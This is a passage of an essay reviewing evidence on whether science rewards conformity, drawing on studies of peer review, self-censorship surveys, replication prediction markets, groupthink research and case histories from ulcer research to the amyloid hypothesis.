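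There is little direct evidence that blinding makes physics more accurate, since teams seldom analyse the same data with and without it. Medicine has better comparisons. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) combined 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% on average, measured by the odds ratio. So expectations can change what careful people record, but these assessors were probably hoping the treatment would work rather than trying to match an earlier figure.

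Blinding also makes agreement more informative. In 2021 physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, published a measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two people outside the team had altered the frequency of the clock on which the result depended and kept the true frequency secret. When the team learned it, their result differed from that of an earlier experiment at Brookhaven by only about 0.6 times the combined error. The team could not have steered their result toward Brookhaven's. However, the two experiments used the same magnet, so they could still share some errors.

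The polling inquiry and Schaefer proposed remedies based on similar reasoning. Sturgis and colleagues recommended that pollsters register each poll's sample size, dates and weighting targets before starting it. Schaefer suggested that astronomers either fix all their choices in advance or publish the distance that every reasonable combination of choices would give. The second option suits work in which the data are already public and the accepted answer is hard to forget.

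None of these methods helps when every team relies on the same faulty input. Blind analysis would not have corrected Millikan's own result, because he would have used the same wrong value for the viscosity of air whether or not he could see the answer.

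## Careers, peer review and self-censorship in science

The rewards scientists get for agreeing and for disagreeing are a more direct test of whether science rewards agreement than the spread of their published figures. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't reward agreement at all, since its best-known reward goes to people who do something new.

### Credit for being first

The sociologist Robert Merton described the priority rule for rewarding scientists in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Under this rule, a scientist who makes a discovery a month after someone else gets almost no credit for it, however hard she worked. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) and Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) argue that a desire for credit can spread scientists across rival approaches better than a pure love of truth would.

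Suppose ten laboratories want to make a vaccine and can each use one of two methods. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has a 30% chance, no matter how many laboratories try them, and whether one method works doesn't depend on whether the other does. If every laboratory picks the more promising method, all ten choose A, and the community has a 60% chance of getting a vaccine.

Now suppose that only the first laboratory to succeed gets credit. Laboratories using the same method are equally likely to finish first, and if both methods work, each method is equally likely to produce the first vaccine. When all ten laboratories use A, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit, but the first to switch to B would have a 21% chance. Laboratories therefore switch until seven use A and three use B, which raises the community's chance of getting a vaccine to 72%.

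If all of science worked like this, a reward for agreement would hardly matter, because anyone who followed the crowd would have to share the credit. But the priority rule rewards scientists for trying different methods, not for reaching different conclusions. A discovery also earns credit only if colleagues accept it. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard explain in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?* that scientists can improve their chances of acceptance by building on well-established work.

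Defenders of the rule think this dependence on colleagues helps science correct itself, since a scientist who builds on someone else's result has a reason to care whether it is right. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard doubt this. They cite studies in which citation counts did not predict whether a finding replicated, and others that attribute hasty, unreliable work to competition for priority.

### What novelty earns

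In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans tried to measure how much scientists gain from originality. They used millions of biomedical abstracts to map which chemicals scientists had studied together. A paper counted as innovative if it introduced a new chemical or a new link between chemicals. Innovative papers were more likely to be highly cited, but Foster and colleagues concluded that the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. That risk is hard to measure from a database of published papers. They suggest that scientists who take this risk are gambling on an exceptional success, such as a major prize.

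Original work also takes longer to be recognized. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles from 2001 in every discipline. They called an article novel if it cited journals that no earlier article had cited together. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to end up among the most-cited 1%, but less likely to be highly cited in their first few years. They also appeared in less prominent journals than expected, and their additional citations came from other fields. A researcher whose contract ends in three years may therefore gain little from such an article before then, even if it eventually becomes highly cited.

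Grant reviewers seem wary of novelty. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a medical school and assigned reviewers to proposals at random (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). In 2,130 reviews, highly novel proposals received lower scores. But reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, which we would not expect if they were rewarding people who worked as they did. Boudreau and colleagues thought reviewers had trouble judging new ideas, and found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

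In these studies, a paper can count as novel without disagreeing with anyone. For example, a paper that links two chemicals for the first time may fit everything chemists already believe. Rewarding new topics could even help preserve mistakes, because scientists who move to new problems are no longer checking the old answers.

### What contradiction earns

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested how referees treat unwelcome results. He sent versions of one manuscript to 75 referees of a journal with a strong behaviourist outlook. Every version described the same methods, but the results supported the referees' presumed view in some and contradicted it in others. Referees rated the methods more highly and were more willing to recommend publication when the results supported that view.

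This may have been honest scepticism rather than simple prejudice, since a referee with good grounds for the accepted view should suspect a mistake when a paper contradicts it. But even such scepticism rewards authors for agreeing with their referees. Mahoney's experiment is old and covers one specialty, so we can't use it to estimate how large that reward is today.

Scientists who contradict a result may also find that few people notice. In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied how findings were cited after large projects had repeated well-known experiments from psychology, economics and general science journals. Only 12% of later citations to the findings that had failed to replicate mentioned the failure. But the projects themselves attracted a great deal of attention, so a scientist can build a reputation by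 contradicting dozens of results at once, even though contradicting a single result may only annoy the person who published it.

### Claims about drugs and genes

If close colleagues gain by agreeing, their agreement should be weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested this in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*. They collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene, and compared them with the results of a large programme of automated experiments.

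A claim counted as replicated if the automated experiments showed an effect in the same direction, so random claims would have replicated about half the time. The published claims replicated 56% of the time, or 60% counting only effects that held up across different cells and doses. A claim that failed to replicate wasn't necessarily false, since the automated experiments make mistakes too.

Danchev and colleagues then examined 2,493 claims that more than one paper supported and that had a consistent effect in the automated experiments. They called a community centralised if a few authors had written many of the papers on a claim while the rest had written only one. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds in the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would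 have a 52% chance. Most communities lie between these extremes, so typical differences are smaller.

Claims also replicated more often when the papers supporting them had fewer authors in common. But papers with shared authors agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. A reader who counted supporting papers would therefore have been most confident in claims where each extra paper added little evidence. According to the statistical model, a widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

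The statistician Andrew Gelman offered another explanation in the blog post *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*. Outside laboratories may prefer to study the results that are most likely to hold generally. Decentralised communities would then form around claims that were already sound, rather than making claims more reliable. Evans replied that outsiders could hardly know in advance which claims were right, and that laboratories were more likely to be withholding results that contradicted their own earlier work. Danchev added that if outsiders were merely avoiding shaky claims, the insiders' papers on those claims should conflict with one another, and they rarely did. He accepted that the findings were correlations.

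Danchev's argument is reasonable, but the agreement may have a more ordinary explanation. A team that repeats its own procedure on the same kind of cell will tend to get the same answer again, right or wrong, even if it publishes everything. Making data and code public can have the same effect between teams. Duede and Evans argue that the most successful early versions can become standard and crowd out alternatives. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that agreement means less when research teams overlap, but it can't show how much of the overlap, or of the agreement, comes from a reward.

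### When a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Several studies have tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new theories, and found little evidence that they are. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin asked instead whether other scientists behave differently after a leading scientist dies.

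Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They defined each scientist's subfields with an algorithm that used titles, abstracts and subject keywords to find papers on the same topics as the scientist's recent work. They then compared 3,076 such subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths.

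After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 21% fewer papers relative to the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 9% more. Within five years the newcomers had made up for the lost papers. The increase was greatest among papers that later became highly cited.

| Papers by people who had never worked with the star | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| All papers | +9% |
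| Least-cited quarter of papers | −3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile for citations | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Most-cited 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions but drew on newer ideas and on literature from outside it.

The stars had apparently not kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase was 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and 4% in those of the less cited.

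Some of the stars' collaborators did have such power. Among the more highly cited stars, outsiders' papers increased by 14% if few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels. If more of them had, outsiders' papers fell by about 8%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no fall. These results fit the tenure model described earlier, which predicts that outsiders will remain at a disadvantage when one camp does the judging. However, the comparisons are correlations and may reflect other differences between subfields.

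It isn't clear that the outsiders had been afraid to disagree. The priority rule alone could have kept them away, because a scientist who expects a star to beat her to every discovery will choose another subject, and may come back when the star dies. Azoulay and colleagues also found no sign that the new papers overturned accepted views. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfields replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows what was lost. The study shows that one person's presence can change what hundreds of others choose to study, but it is weaker evidence that scientists in those fields were holding on to false beliefs, because it measured citations, not accuracy.

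### What scientists say they hold back

Studies of published papers miss what scientists chose not to say. Kuran's theory of preference falsification, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), explains why these omissions could matter so much. In his account, people speaking in public weigh their wish to be truthful against how others will treat them. That treatment depends partly on how many people already express the same view, so each person's silence makes it harder for the next to speak.

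Suppose ten scientists all doubt a famous result. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second scientist were slightly more cautious and waited for two people, only the first would ever speak. The result would then seem to have a lone critic, even though all ten still doubt it.

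Kuran also argues that when people hide their opinions, they hide their reasons too. Colleagues who might have been persuaded never hear those reasons, and may come to sincerely believe a view that everyone else only appears to hold.

Researchers can survey scientists privately about what they keep to themselves. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues asked about ten statements, mostly about sex, race or evolution. The statements came from interviews in which 41 scholars named conclusions they considered taboo. In late 2021, the team invited 4,603 professors at 133 universities to take part, and 470 answered at least some of the questions.

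For every statement, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Their average reluctance to share their beliefs ranged from 26 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the statement. For nine of the ten statements, professors who thought it was true were more reluctant to speak than those who thought it was false. The exception was the statement that academia discriminates against Black people, where those who doubted it were more reluctant.

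Such a difference can give a false impression of opinion in a field. If 50 psychologists accept a claim and 50 reject it, but only 40% of the first group and 70% of the second will speak, then listeners hear from 20 supporters and 35 opponents. Support for the claim appears to be 36% when it is really 50%. We can't infer from this whether the claim is true, and Clark and colleagues take no position on that.

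The professors worried most about attacks on social media (64 out of 100) and being ostracised by colleagues (55), and much less about being fired (18). But when Clark and colleagues asked the professors how strongly they would support punishing someone who drew the most taboo conclusions, the averages were only 15 for ostracism and 6 for firing. The professors may have overestimated their colleagues' hostility, or a few hostile colleagues may be enough to frighten everyone else.

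Tenure made almost no difference to how much they held back, but in a larger survey, faculty without tenure were more likely to censor themselves. For that survey, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, questioned 6,269 academics at 55 American colleges and universities (Honeycutt, 2024, *Silence in the Classroom*). It found that 35% had recently toned down their writing to avoid controversy. In the 1950s, when professors suspected of communist sympathies could lose their jobs, only 9% of social scientists said they had done so. The newer figure covers all disciplines, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

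Few of these questions distinguish colleagues from students, administrators and politicians, but one in FIRE's 2022 survey did. According to Heterodox Academy, another advocacy group, 34% of faculty in that survey said that other faculty had pressed them to avoid controversial research.

Pressure from outside universities has since grown. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* describes a survey from autumn 2025, when 21 American states had laws limiting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Of about 4,000 researchers who replied, 20% had avoided some research topics because of state laws or policies, and 29% had done so in the states with these laws. Avoiding topics for this reason is conformity to legislators, and would count as a response to rewards for agreement only if it led researchers to match one another, but it can likewise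 keep evidence from being gathered.

All these figures depend on who chose to reply. About 10% of those invited answered Clark and colleagues' survey, and 3% answered Ithaka S+R's. If researchers who had avoided a topic were twice as likely to reply to Ithaka S+R as those who hadn't, the true share would be 11% instead of 20%. The figures could also be too low, since people who hide their opinions at work may not trust an anonymous survey. Clark and colleagues' respondents were similar to psychology professors overall in age, sex, rank and politics, but nobody can check whether they were equally cautious.

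The choice of topics is probably a bigger limitation. Clark and colleagues asked about conclusions that psychologists had already named as taboo. A biochemist who doubts a colleague's measurement faces a different and probably much smaller risk, and we can learn little about her from these surveys.

### Betting on replications

Prediction markets can show what researchers think of ordinary findings without making them criticise anyone in public. Before a team repeats an experiment, researchers trade a contract that pays a dollar if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively think the finding has roughly a 30% chance of replicating. They make money by predicting the result correctly, whether or not they agree with the published finding.

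Anna Dreber, Thomas Pfeiffer and colleagues ran prediction markets on replications of psychology experiments for *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (2015). Of the 41 findings with a result, 16 replicated. Traders had put the average chance of replication at 55%, which was too optimistic but far more doubtful than a reader who trusted the journals would have been. If a market estimate above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the market was right about 29 of the 41 findings (71%). Someone who had bet against every finding would have been right 61% of the time.

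Prediction markets did better in a later test. For a 2018 article, Colin Camerer, Anna Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from the journals Nature and Science, and 13 replicated (62%). The average market price had been 63 cents. Prices also tended to be higher for the findings that replicated, with a correlation of 0.84 between prices and outcomes. In *Predicting Replicability* (2021), Michael Gordon, Domenico Viganola and colleagues combined four such projects, covering 103 findings. About half of the findings had replicated, and the markets had predicted 73% of the 103 outcomes correctly.

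Researchers therefore had doubts that did not appear in the published literature. These doubts may not have been secret, even though their absence from the literature looks like preference falsification. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2020) gave people with no training in social science short descriptions of 27 studies in the field, and they correctly predicted whether each study would replicate 59% of the time. Accuracy was 67% when the descriptions included the strength of the original statistical evidence. Much of what the traders knew was probably visible to anyone who read the papers sceptically.

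Researchers also revealed their doubts without being paid. In the combined data, answers to a simple survey before trading predicted the outcomes almost as well as the market prices did (a correlation of 0.56 against 0.58). If fear had been the main reason for their silence, they might have been less frank with the organisers. More likely, nobody had asked them. A psychologist who suspects that a finding is false needs months to test it, and may then struggle to publish the result. She may stay silent because she gains nothing by speaking, even if no one would punish her for it. The literature then shows more agreement than exists among its readers, much as it would if they were rewarded for agreeing.

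### Where the reward seems strongest

In most of science the reward for agreement appears to be moderate, and it probably influences what people choose to study more than what they report finding. The evidence from star scientists in the life sciences fits this description, since outsiders avoided certain subjects but there is little sign that they misreported their results. The reward may still be large for people whose next job depends on a few specialists who all hold the same view.

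The reward for agreement can vary greatly within one discipline, as it does in psychology. Many psychology professors expect to suffer socially for saying what they believe about race and sex, and their fear is probably strong enough to distort the apparent consensus. But psychologists readily shared their doubts when asked whether a typical laboratory finding would replicate.

Economics may reward agreement through its journals. In the blog post *I have seen the future of science*, Gelman gives his informed opinion, without measurements, that judging economists mainly by their publications in five leading journals can enforce conformity in methods, subjects and even conclusions. The reward for agreement is probably weakest in mathematics, where a counterexample can settle a dispute quickly and its author gets the credit no matter how many people believed the opposite.

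## Groupthink and other case histories

Case histories can sometimes show how a particular group came to be wrong, because memos and memoirs may record what members thought but did not say. Surveys and citation counts describe many scientists at once and can't show this. The most useful histories here show what people privately believed, what they lost by dissenting, and whether the evidence available at the time justified resisting the new idea.

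### Janis's theory

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had approved the plan with little open disagreement. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had opposed it in private memos but said little in the meetings, for which he later reproached himself. The president's brother Robert had taken Schlesinger aside and told him to stop pressing his doubts.

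Irving Janis made the Bay of Pigs invasion his leading example of groupthink in a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982. He also drew the theory from three other American failures, which were the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam war. He later added the Watergate cover-up. He contrasted these with two decisions he thought careful, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) sets out the full model, in which each stage in the table makes the next more likely.

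| Stage | What Janis listed |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the group | Close ties between members, isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favourite option, no methodical procedure, similar backgrounds and views |
| Conditions in the situation | Stress from an outside threat, low self-esteem after failures, excessive difficulties or moral dilemmas |
| Symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's own morality, explaining away warnings, stereotyped views of opponents, self-censorship, illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, "mindguards" who keep out unwelcome information |
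| Defects in the decision | Few alternatives considered, aims not fully surveyed, risks ignored, rejected options never reconsidered, poor search for information, biased use of it, no fallback plan |

Schlesinger kept quiet to keep his colleagues' goodwill, but members of such a group may also agree sincerely. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes a 1989 reanalysis of groupthink cases by Clark McCauley. McCauley concluded that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, members had agreed in public without being privately convinced, while in the other cases they had come to believe what the group believed. Roderick Kramer went through declassified documents in 1998 and thought political calculation explained the Bay of Pigs decision at least as well as groupthink did.

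### How the theory fared when tested

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) ran the most thorough test of groupthink on historical cases. They used a standard set of statements to record how historians and other writers had described the groups behind ten government decisions. They then compared each description with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The results confirmed how Janis had sorted his seven cases.

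That is less impressive than it sounds, because the writers knew how each decision had turned out, and people who know that a plan failed tend to describe the planning as careless. However, the accounts of President Carter's disastrous attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980 count against this objection, because they did not fit the groupthink pattern.

Tetlock and colleagues also tested the links between the stages of Janis's model. Faults in how a group was organised predicted a push for unanimity, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which predicted a defective decision. But they found no support for the roles of a stressful situation or of close ties between members, which Janis considered the most important condition.

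Experiments have given similar results. Esser reviewed 11 of them, most with small groups of students solving a problem together. Close-knit groups were not reliably worse, and in several experiments their members censored themselves less than members of other groups. People may find it easier to disagree with friends. Leaders who pushed their own solution did harm more consistently, since their groups generally considered fewer options or facts.

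In an experiment especially relevant to rewarded agreement, Carrie Leana (1985) found that groups with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution, even though members privately agreed with their group's decision less than members of other groups did. An outsider who saw only the decision would have overestimated how much the members supported it.

In the broadest laboratory test of Janis's model, Won-Woo Park (2000) gave 64 groups of four students a role-playing exercise and checked 23 predictions. According to *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), only two of the predictions held up, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. But students who have just met and whose decision affects nobody are a poor substitute for a president's advisers, so the experiment is better evidence about how far the theory generalises than about the cases Janis studied.

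Robert Baron, who had run the line-up experiment described earlier, argued in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005) that the symptoms were real and common, but that Janis was mistaken in thinking they required close friends under stress. Baron thought it was enough that members identify with the group, that one view has begun to prevail, and that members doubt their own ability to judge the question. Many research groups would meet these conditions in their ordinary work.

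If Baron is right, finding the symptoms in a group that failed proves little, because groups that succeeded may have had them too. Rose cites a study that found evidence of groupthink in American decisions that turned out well, made during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Aldag complains that many people now use the word for whatever happened before a bad outcome, so every bad outcome confirms the theory. Janis himself would call a case groupthink only if it had nearly all the symptoms, together with the conditions and the defects.

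The parts of the theory that have held up best concern leaders and procedures. These parts also apply most directly to science, where a laboratory head may announce the expected result before anyone has looked at the data.

### How denial can spread

Janis described groups that shared an illusion. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) explains why even a sensible person might go on sharing it. In Bénabou's model, nobody earns anything by matching the others and everyone sees the same evidence, so neither a reward for agreement nor an information cascade can cause the illusion. Instead, people enjoy hope and suffer dread while they wait for an outcome, which tempts them to ignore bad news.

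Each member's final payoff is

θ × [αe + (1 − α)ē],

where θ is the value of a joint project, e is 1 if she works on it and 0 if she stops, ē is the average of the others' choices, and α is the weight of her own effort in her result.

Suppose five researchers share a project. It is worth 10 to each of them if it is sound and −10 if it is flawed, provided that everyone works on it. Each person's own effort has a weight of 0.2, and working costs her 1. While she waits, she also feels hope or dread worth 0.2 times the payoff she expects. Then news arrives that the project is flawed. A researcher who faces the facts stops work. One who denies them carries on and expects to receive 10. (To keep the sums short, she is assumed to convince herself completely.)

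| What the other four do | Her total if she faces the facts | Her total if she denies them |
|---|---|---|
| Face the facts and stop | 0 | −1 (effort −1, hope +2, final loss −2) |
| Deny them and carry on | −9.6 (dread −1.6, final loss −8) | −9 (effort −1, hope +2, final loss −10) |

If the others face the facts, so should she. If they carry on, she will lose 8 whatever she does. Facing the facts would then add 1.6 of dread, while denial would cost her an extra 3 in effort and losses but give her 2 of hope, so she is slightly better off joining in. The group can therefore settle into either realism, where each member ends up with 0, or denial, where each ends up with −9.

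Denial spreads in this way only if it harms other people. If a person benefits from her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm, the bad news is easier to accept and she is more likely to face it. Bénabou also shows that subordinates tend to take their beliefs from their leaders, whose mistakes affect subordinates more than the reverse. And a group may want to protect dissenters before any bad news comes, even though everyone would want to silence them once it did.

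As evidence of sincere denial, Bénabou cites what people did with their own money before the 2008 financial crisis. Mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak of the market. The managers apparently believed what their firms were telling investors.

The model probably fits a single laboratory better than a whole field. Members of a laboratory all suffer if its main result turns out to be false, whereas a rival elsewhere in the field can build a reputation by refuting it. But if nearly everyone in a field depends on the same theory for grants and students, the field may behave more like a laboratory.

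### Handwashing and smallpox

The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis worked in a Vienna maternity clinic where student doctors delivered babies. About 10% of the mothers died of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the neighbouring clinic run by midwives. In 1847 he concluded that students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the dissecting room and made them wash their hands. Deaths fell to about 1% the following year. In the familiar story, which Weatherall and O'Connor retell, offended colleagues rejected the practice and conformity reinforced their choice, but Weatherall and O'Connor admit that nobody can know how much conformity mattered. Historians add that Semmelweis relied mainly on friends to publicise his results and did not publish his full account until 1861. He also insisted that decaying matter caused every case, while many of his critics already thought the disease could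 have several causes, including contagion. Their doubts about his theory were reasonable, but the fall in deaths was a strong reason to try handwashing, which was cheap. He lost his post in 1849, after the failed revolution of 1848, so politics as well as his views may have counted against him. Most of his opponents seem to have been sincere, so the case is better evidence of stubbornness than of rewarded agreement.

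Variolation is a clearer example of a gap between belief and action. It meant infecting a healthy person with matter from a smallpox sore, which usually caused a mild illness and then lasting protection. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had seen it in Turkey and promoted it in London from 1721. According to Weatherall and O'Connor, her doctor, Charles Maitland, knew that it worked but hesitated to perform it in front of other British physicians. It became fashionable after Princess Caroline had two of her daughters treated in 1722, so conformity first slowed the practice and then helped it spread. But the physicians had good reasons for caution. Of about 900 variolations recorded by 1728, 17 ended in death, and a treated person could give smallpox to others. Natural smallpox killed a far larger share of those who caught it, but doctors needed several years of records to make that comparison, so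 their caution was easier to defend in 1721 than by 1728.

### Stomach ulcers

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. For most of the twentieth century doctors blamed acid or stress. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, Australia, identified the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*, which turned out to be the major cause. They received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

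Some scientists had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused peptic ulcers. In the usual account, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer ended that line of research in 1954, when he examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. His stain was unsuitable for detecting them. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman argued that the wide acceptance of Palmer's result had ended a useful variety of research too early. A whole field can make this kind of mistake without any reward for agreement, as in the basic network model described earlier.

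Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers had still held a variety of theories that Palmer's study could have ended. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published between 1943 and 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed it in any detail, while 145 used words containing "acid". The field had apparently dropped the bacterial theory at least ten years before Palmer's study.

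Doctors had respectable reasons for dropping the theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. One early researcher, Edward Rosenow, thought that ulcers came from infections around the mouth and recommended cutting out the infected parts, which was dangerous and impractical. Treatments based on the acid theory, however, helped patients. From 1943 surgeons could cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, and this remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which seemed to support the idea that stress caused them.

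The search is good evidence that Palmer did not cause the consensus, but it doesn't show whether the consensus was premature. Radomski and colleagues looked only at papers in English from one decade, and the theory had already faded by then. A search of published papers also can't show whether anyone kept quiet. Buzás (2004), in *A helicobacter pylori felfedezésének története*, a Hungarian history of the discovery, partly blames excessive belief in what leading figures said.

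There was also some evidence for the bacterial theory. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that one stain was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper but used that stain anyway. Šešelja and Christian Straßer had argued in 2014 that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. That seems right, but it only means a few laboratories should have kept working on it. A doctor who treated ulcers by reducing acid in 1955 was following the better-supported theory.

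Dissenters risked rejection and punishment. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958. He could not get his results published, and a disciplinary committee fined him in 1968. The Australian society of gastroenterologists rejected Marshall's report in 1983, when it accepted 56 of 67 submissions, but *The Lancet* published his and Warren's main paper the following year.

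*Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses* dates general acceptance to 1994, when a panel of the National Institutes of Health endorsed the bacterial theory. The ten-year delay seems to reflect the pace of the evidence more than stubborn resistance. Most people who carry the bacterium never develop an ulcer, and finding it in patients did not prove that it had made them ill. Doctors needed trials to see whether killing the bacteria helped. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, a year before the panel's endorsement, ulcers returned within a year in 8% of patients who had taken antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug, compared with 86% of those who had taken the drug alone.

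Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a replacement for the Palmer story. A scientific community rarely abandons a good theory altogether. More often it splits, and the dispute keeps both sides working.

### Dissenters who were wrong

People remember Semmelweis and Marshall because the majority turned out to be wrong, and have mostly forgotten the dissenters whom the majority was right to reject. Peter Duesberg, an eminent virologist in California, argued from 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS. He lost a major research grant and struggled to publish his views, a heavier penalty than any Marshall faced. South Africa's government took such views seriously and delayed treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

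Studying only the cases in which the majority was wrong can make conformity seem linked to error when it is not. Suppose that in 1,000 scientific disputes the majority is right 950 times and wrong 50 times, and that it punishes dissenters in half the disputes of each kind. A historian who studies only the 50 errors will find 25 in which the majority punished people who were right, and may conclude that punishment and error go together. The majority also punished dissenters in 475 of the disputes it got right, so it was wrong 5 percent of the time whether or not it punished them.

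To learn whether punishing dissent leads to error, historians would need to compare how often majorities punish it when they are right and when they are wrong. Janis took a small step in that direction by studying two careful decisions, although he chose them knowing that they had succeeded. Researchers can avoid such hindsight by examining a dispute before anyone knows how it will end.

### The amyloid hypothesis

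The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta and tangles of another protein, tau. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the build-up of amyloid sets off the rest of the disease. The best evidence is genetic. Rare mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and people with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, usually develop the same brain changes by about 40. But many old people have plenty of amyloid and no dementia, and a series of drugs that targeted amyloid failed in trials during the 2010s.

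In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published an investigation in the medical news outlet *STAT*, based on more than two dozen interviews with scientists whose ideas did not fit the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease. They told her that for decades the hypothesis's supporters had influenced which papers leading journals accepted, who received grants and tenure, and who spoke at conferences. Some called the supporters a cabal. If their accounts are accurate, Alzheimer's research rewarded agreement in nearly all the ways a field can.

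These are the recollections of people who lost competitions that most applicants lose, and applicants can't easily tell whether a referee rejected their proposal because it was weak or to protect a dogma. Still, so many similar complaints are hard to dismiss. They concern the consequences of dissent, and they contain little evidence that the hypothesis's supporters privately doubted it. Drug companies spent billions of dollars testing the hypothesis, which suggests that the companies believed it.

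Fraud is a separate problem. In 2024 *Nature* retracted a much-cited 2006 paper that had linked one form of amyloid to memory loss in rats, because the paper contained manipulated images. The genetic evidence came from other laboratories and did not depend on that paper.

Two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain have since slowed Alzheimer's disease in large trials. Both trials rated dementia on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse.

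| Antibody | Patients | Length of trial | Average worsening on placebo | Average worsening on the antibody | Brain swelling on scans (antibody, placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab (results in 2022) | 1,795 | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.21 | 13%, 2% |
| Donanemab (results in 2023) | 1,736 | About 17 months | 2.42 | 1.72 | 24%, 2% |

Lecanemab therefore slowed decline by 27% and donanemab by 29%. If patients worsen at a steady rate, those on lecanemab had declined about as much after a year and a half as those on placebo had five months earlier. The difference is small compared with how much patients vary. A rough calculation from the trial's margin of error gives a 55% chance that a randomly chosen patient on lecanemab did better than one on placebo, where 50% would mean no effect. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but a few patients died.

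Researchers disagree about whether patients would notice such a benefit. One common guideline treats a change of 1 to 2 points on this scale as meaningful for an individual, and neither drug's average effect reaches that. Supporters reply that the benefit may grow with longer treatment. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have approved both drugs. In England, the body that decides which treatments are worth paying for recommended against both in June 2025 because it judged the benefits too small for the cost.

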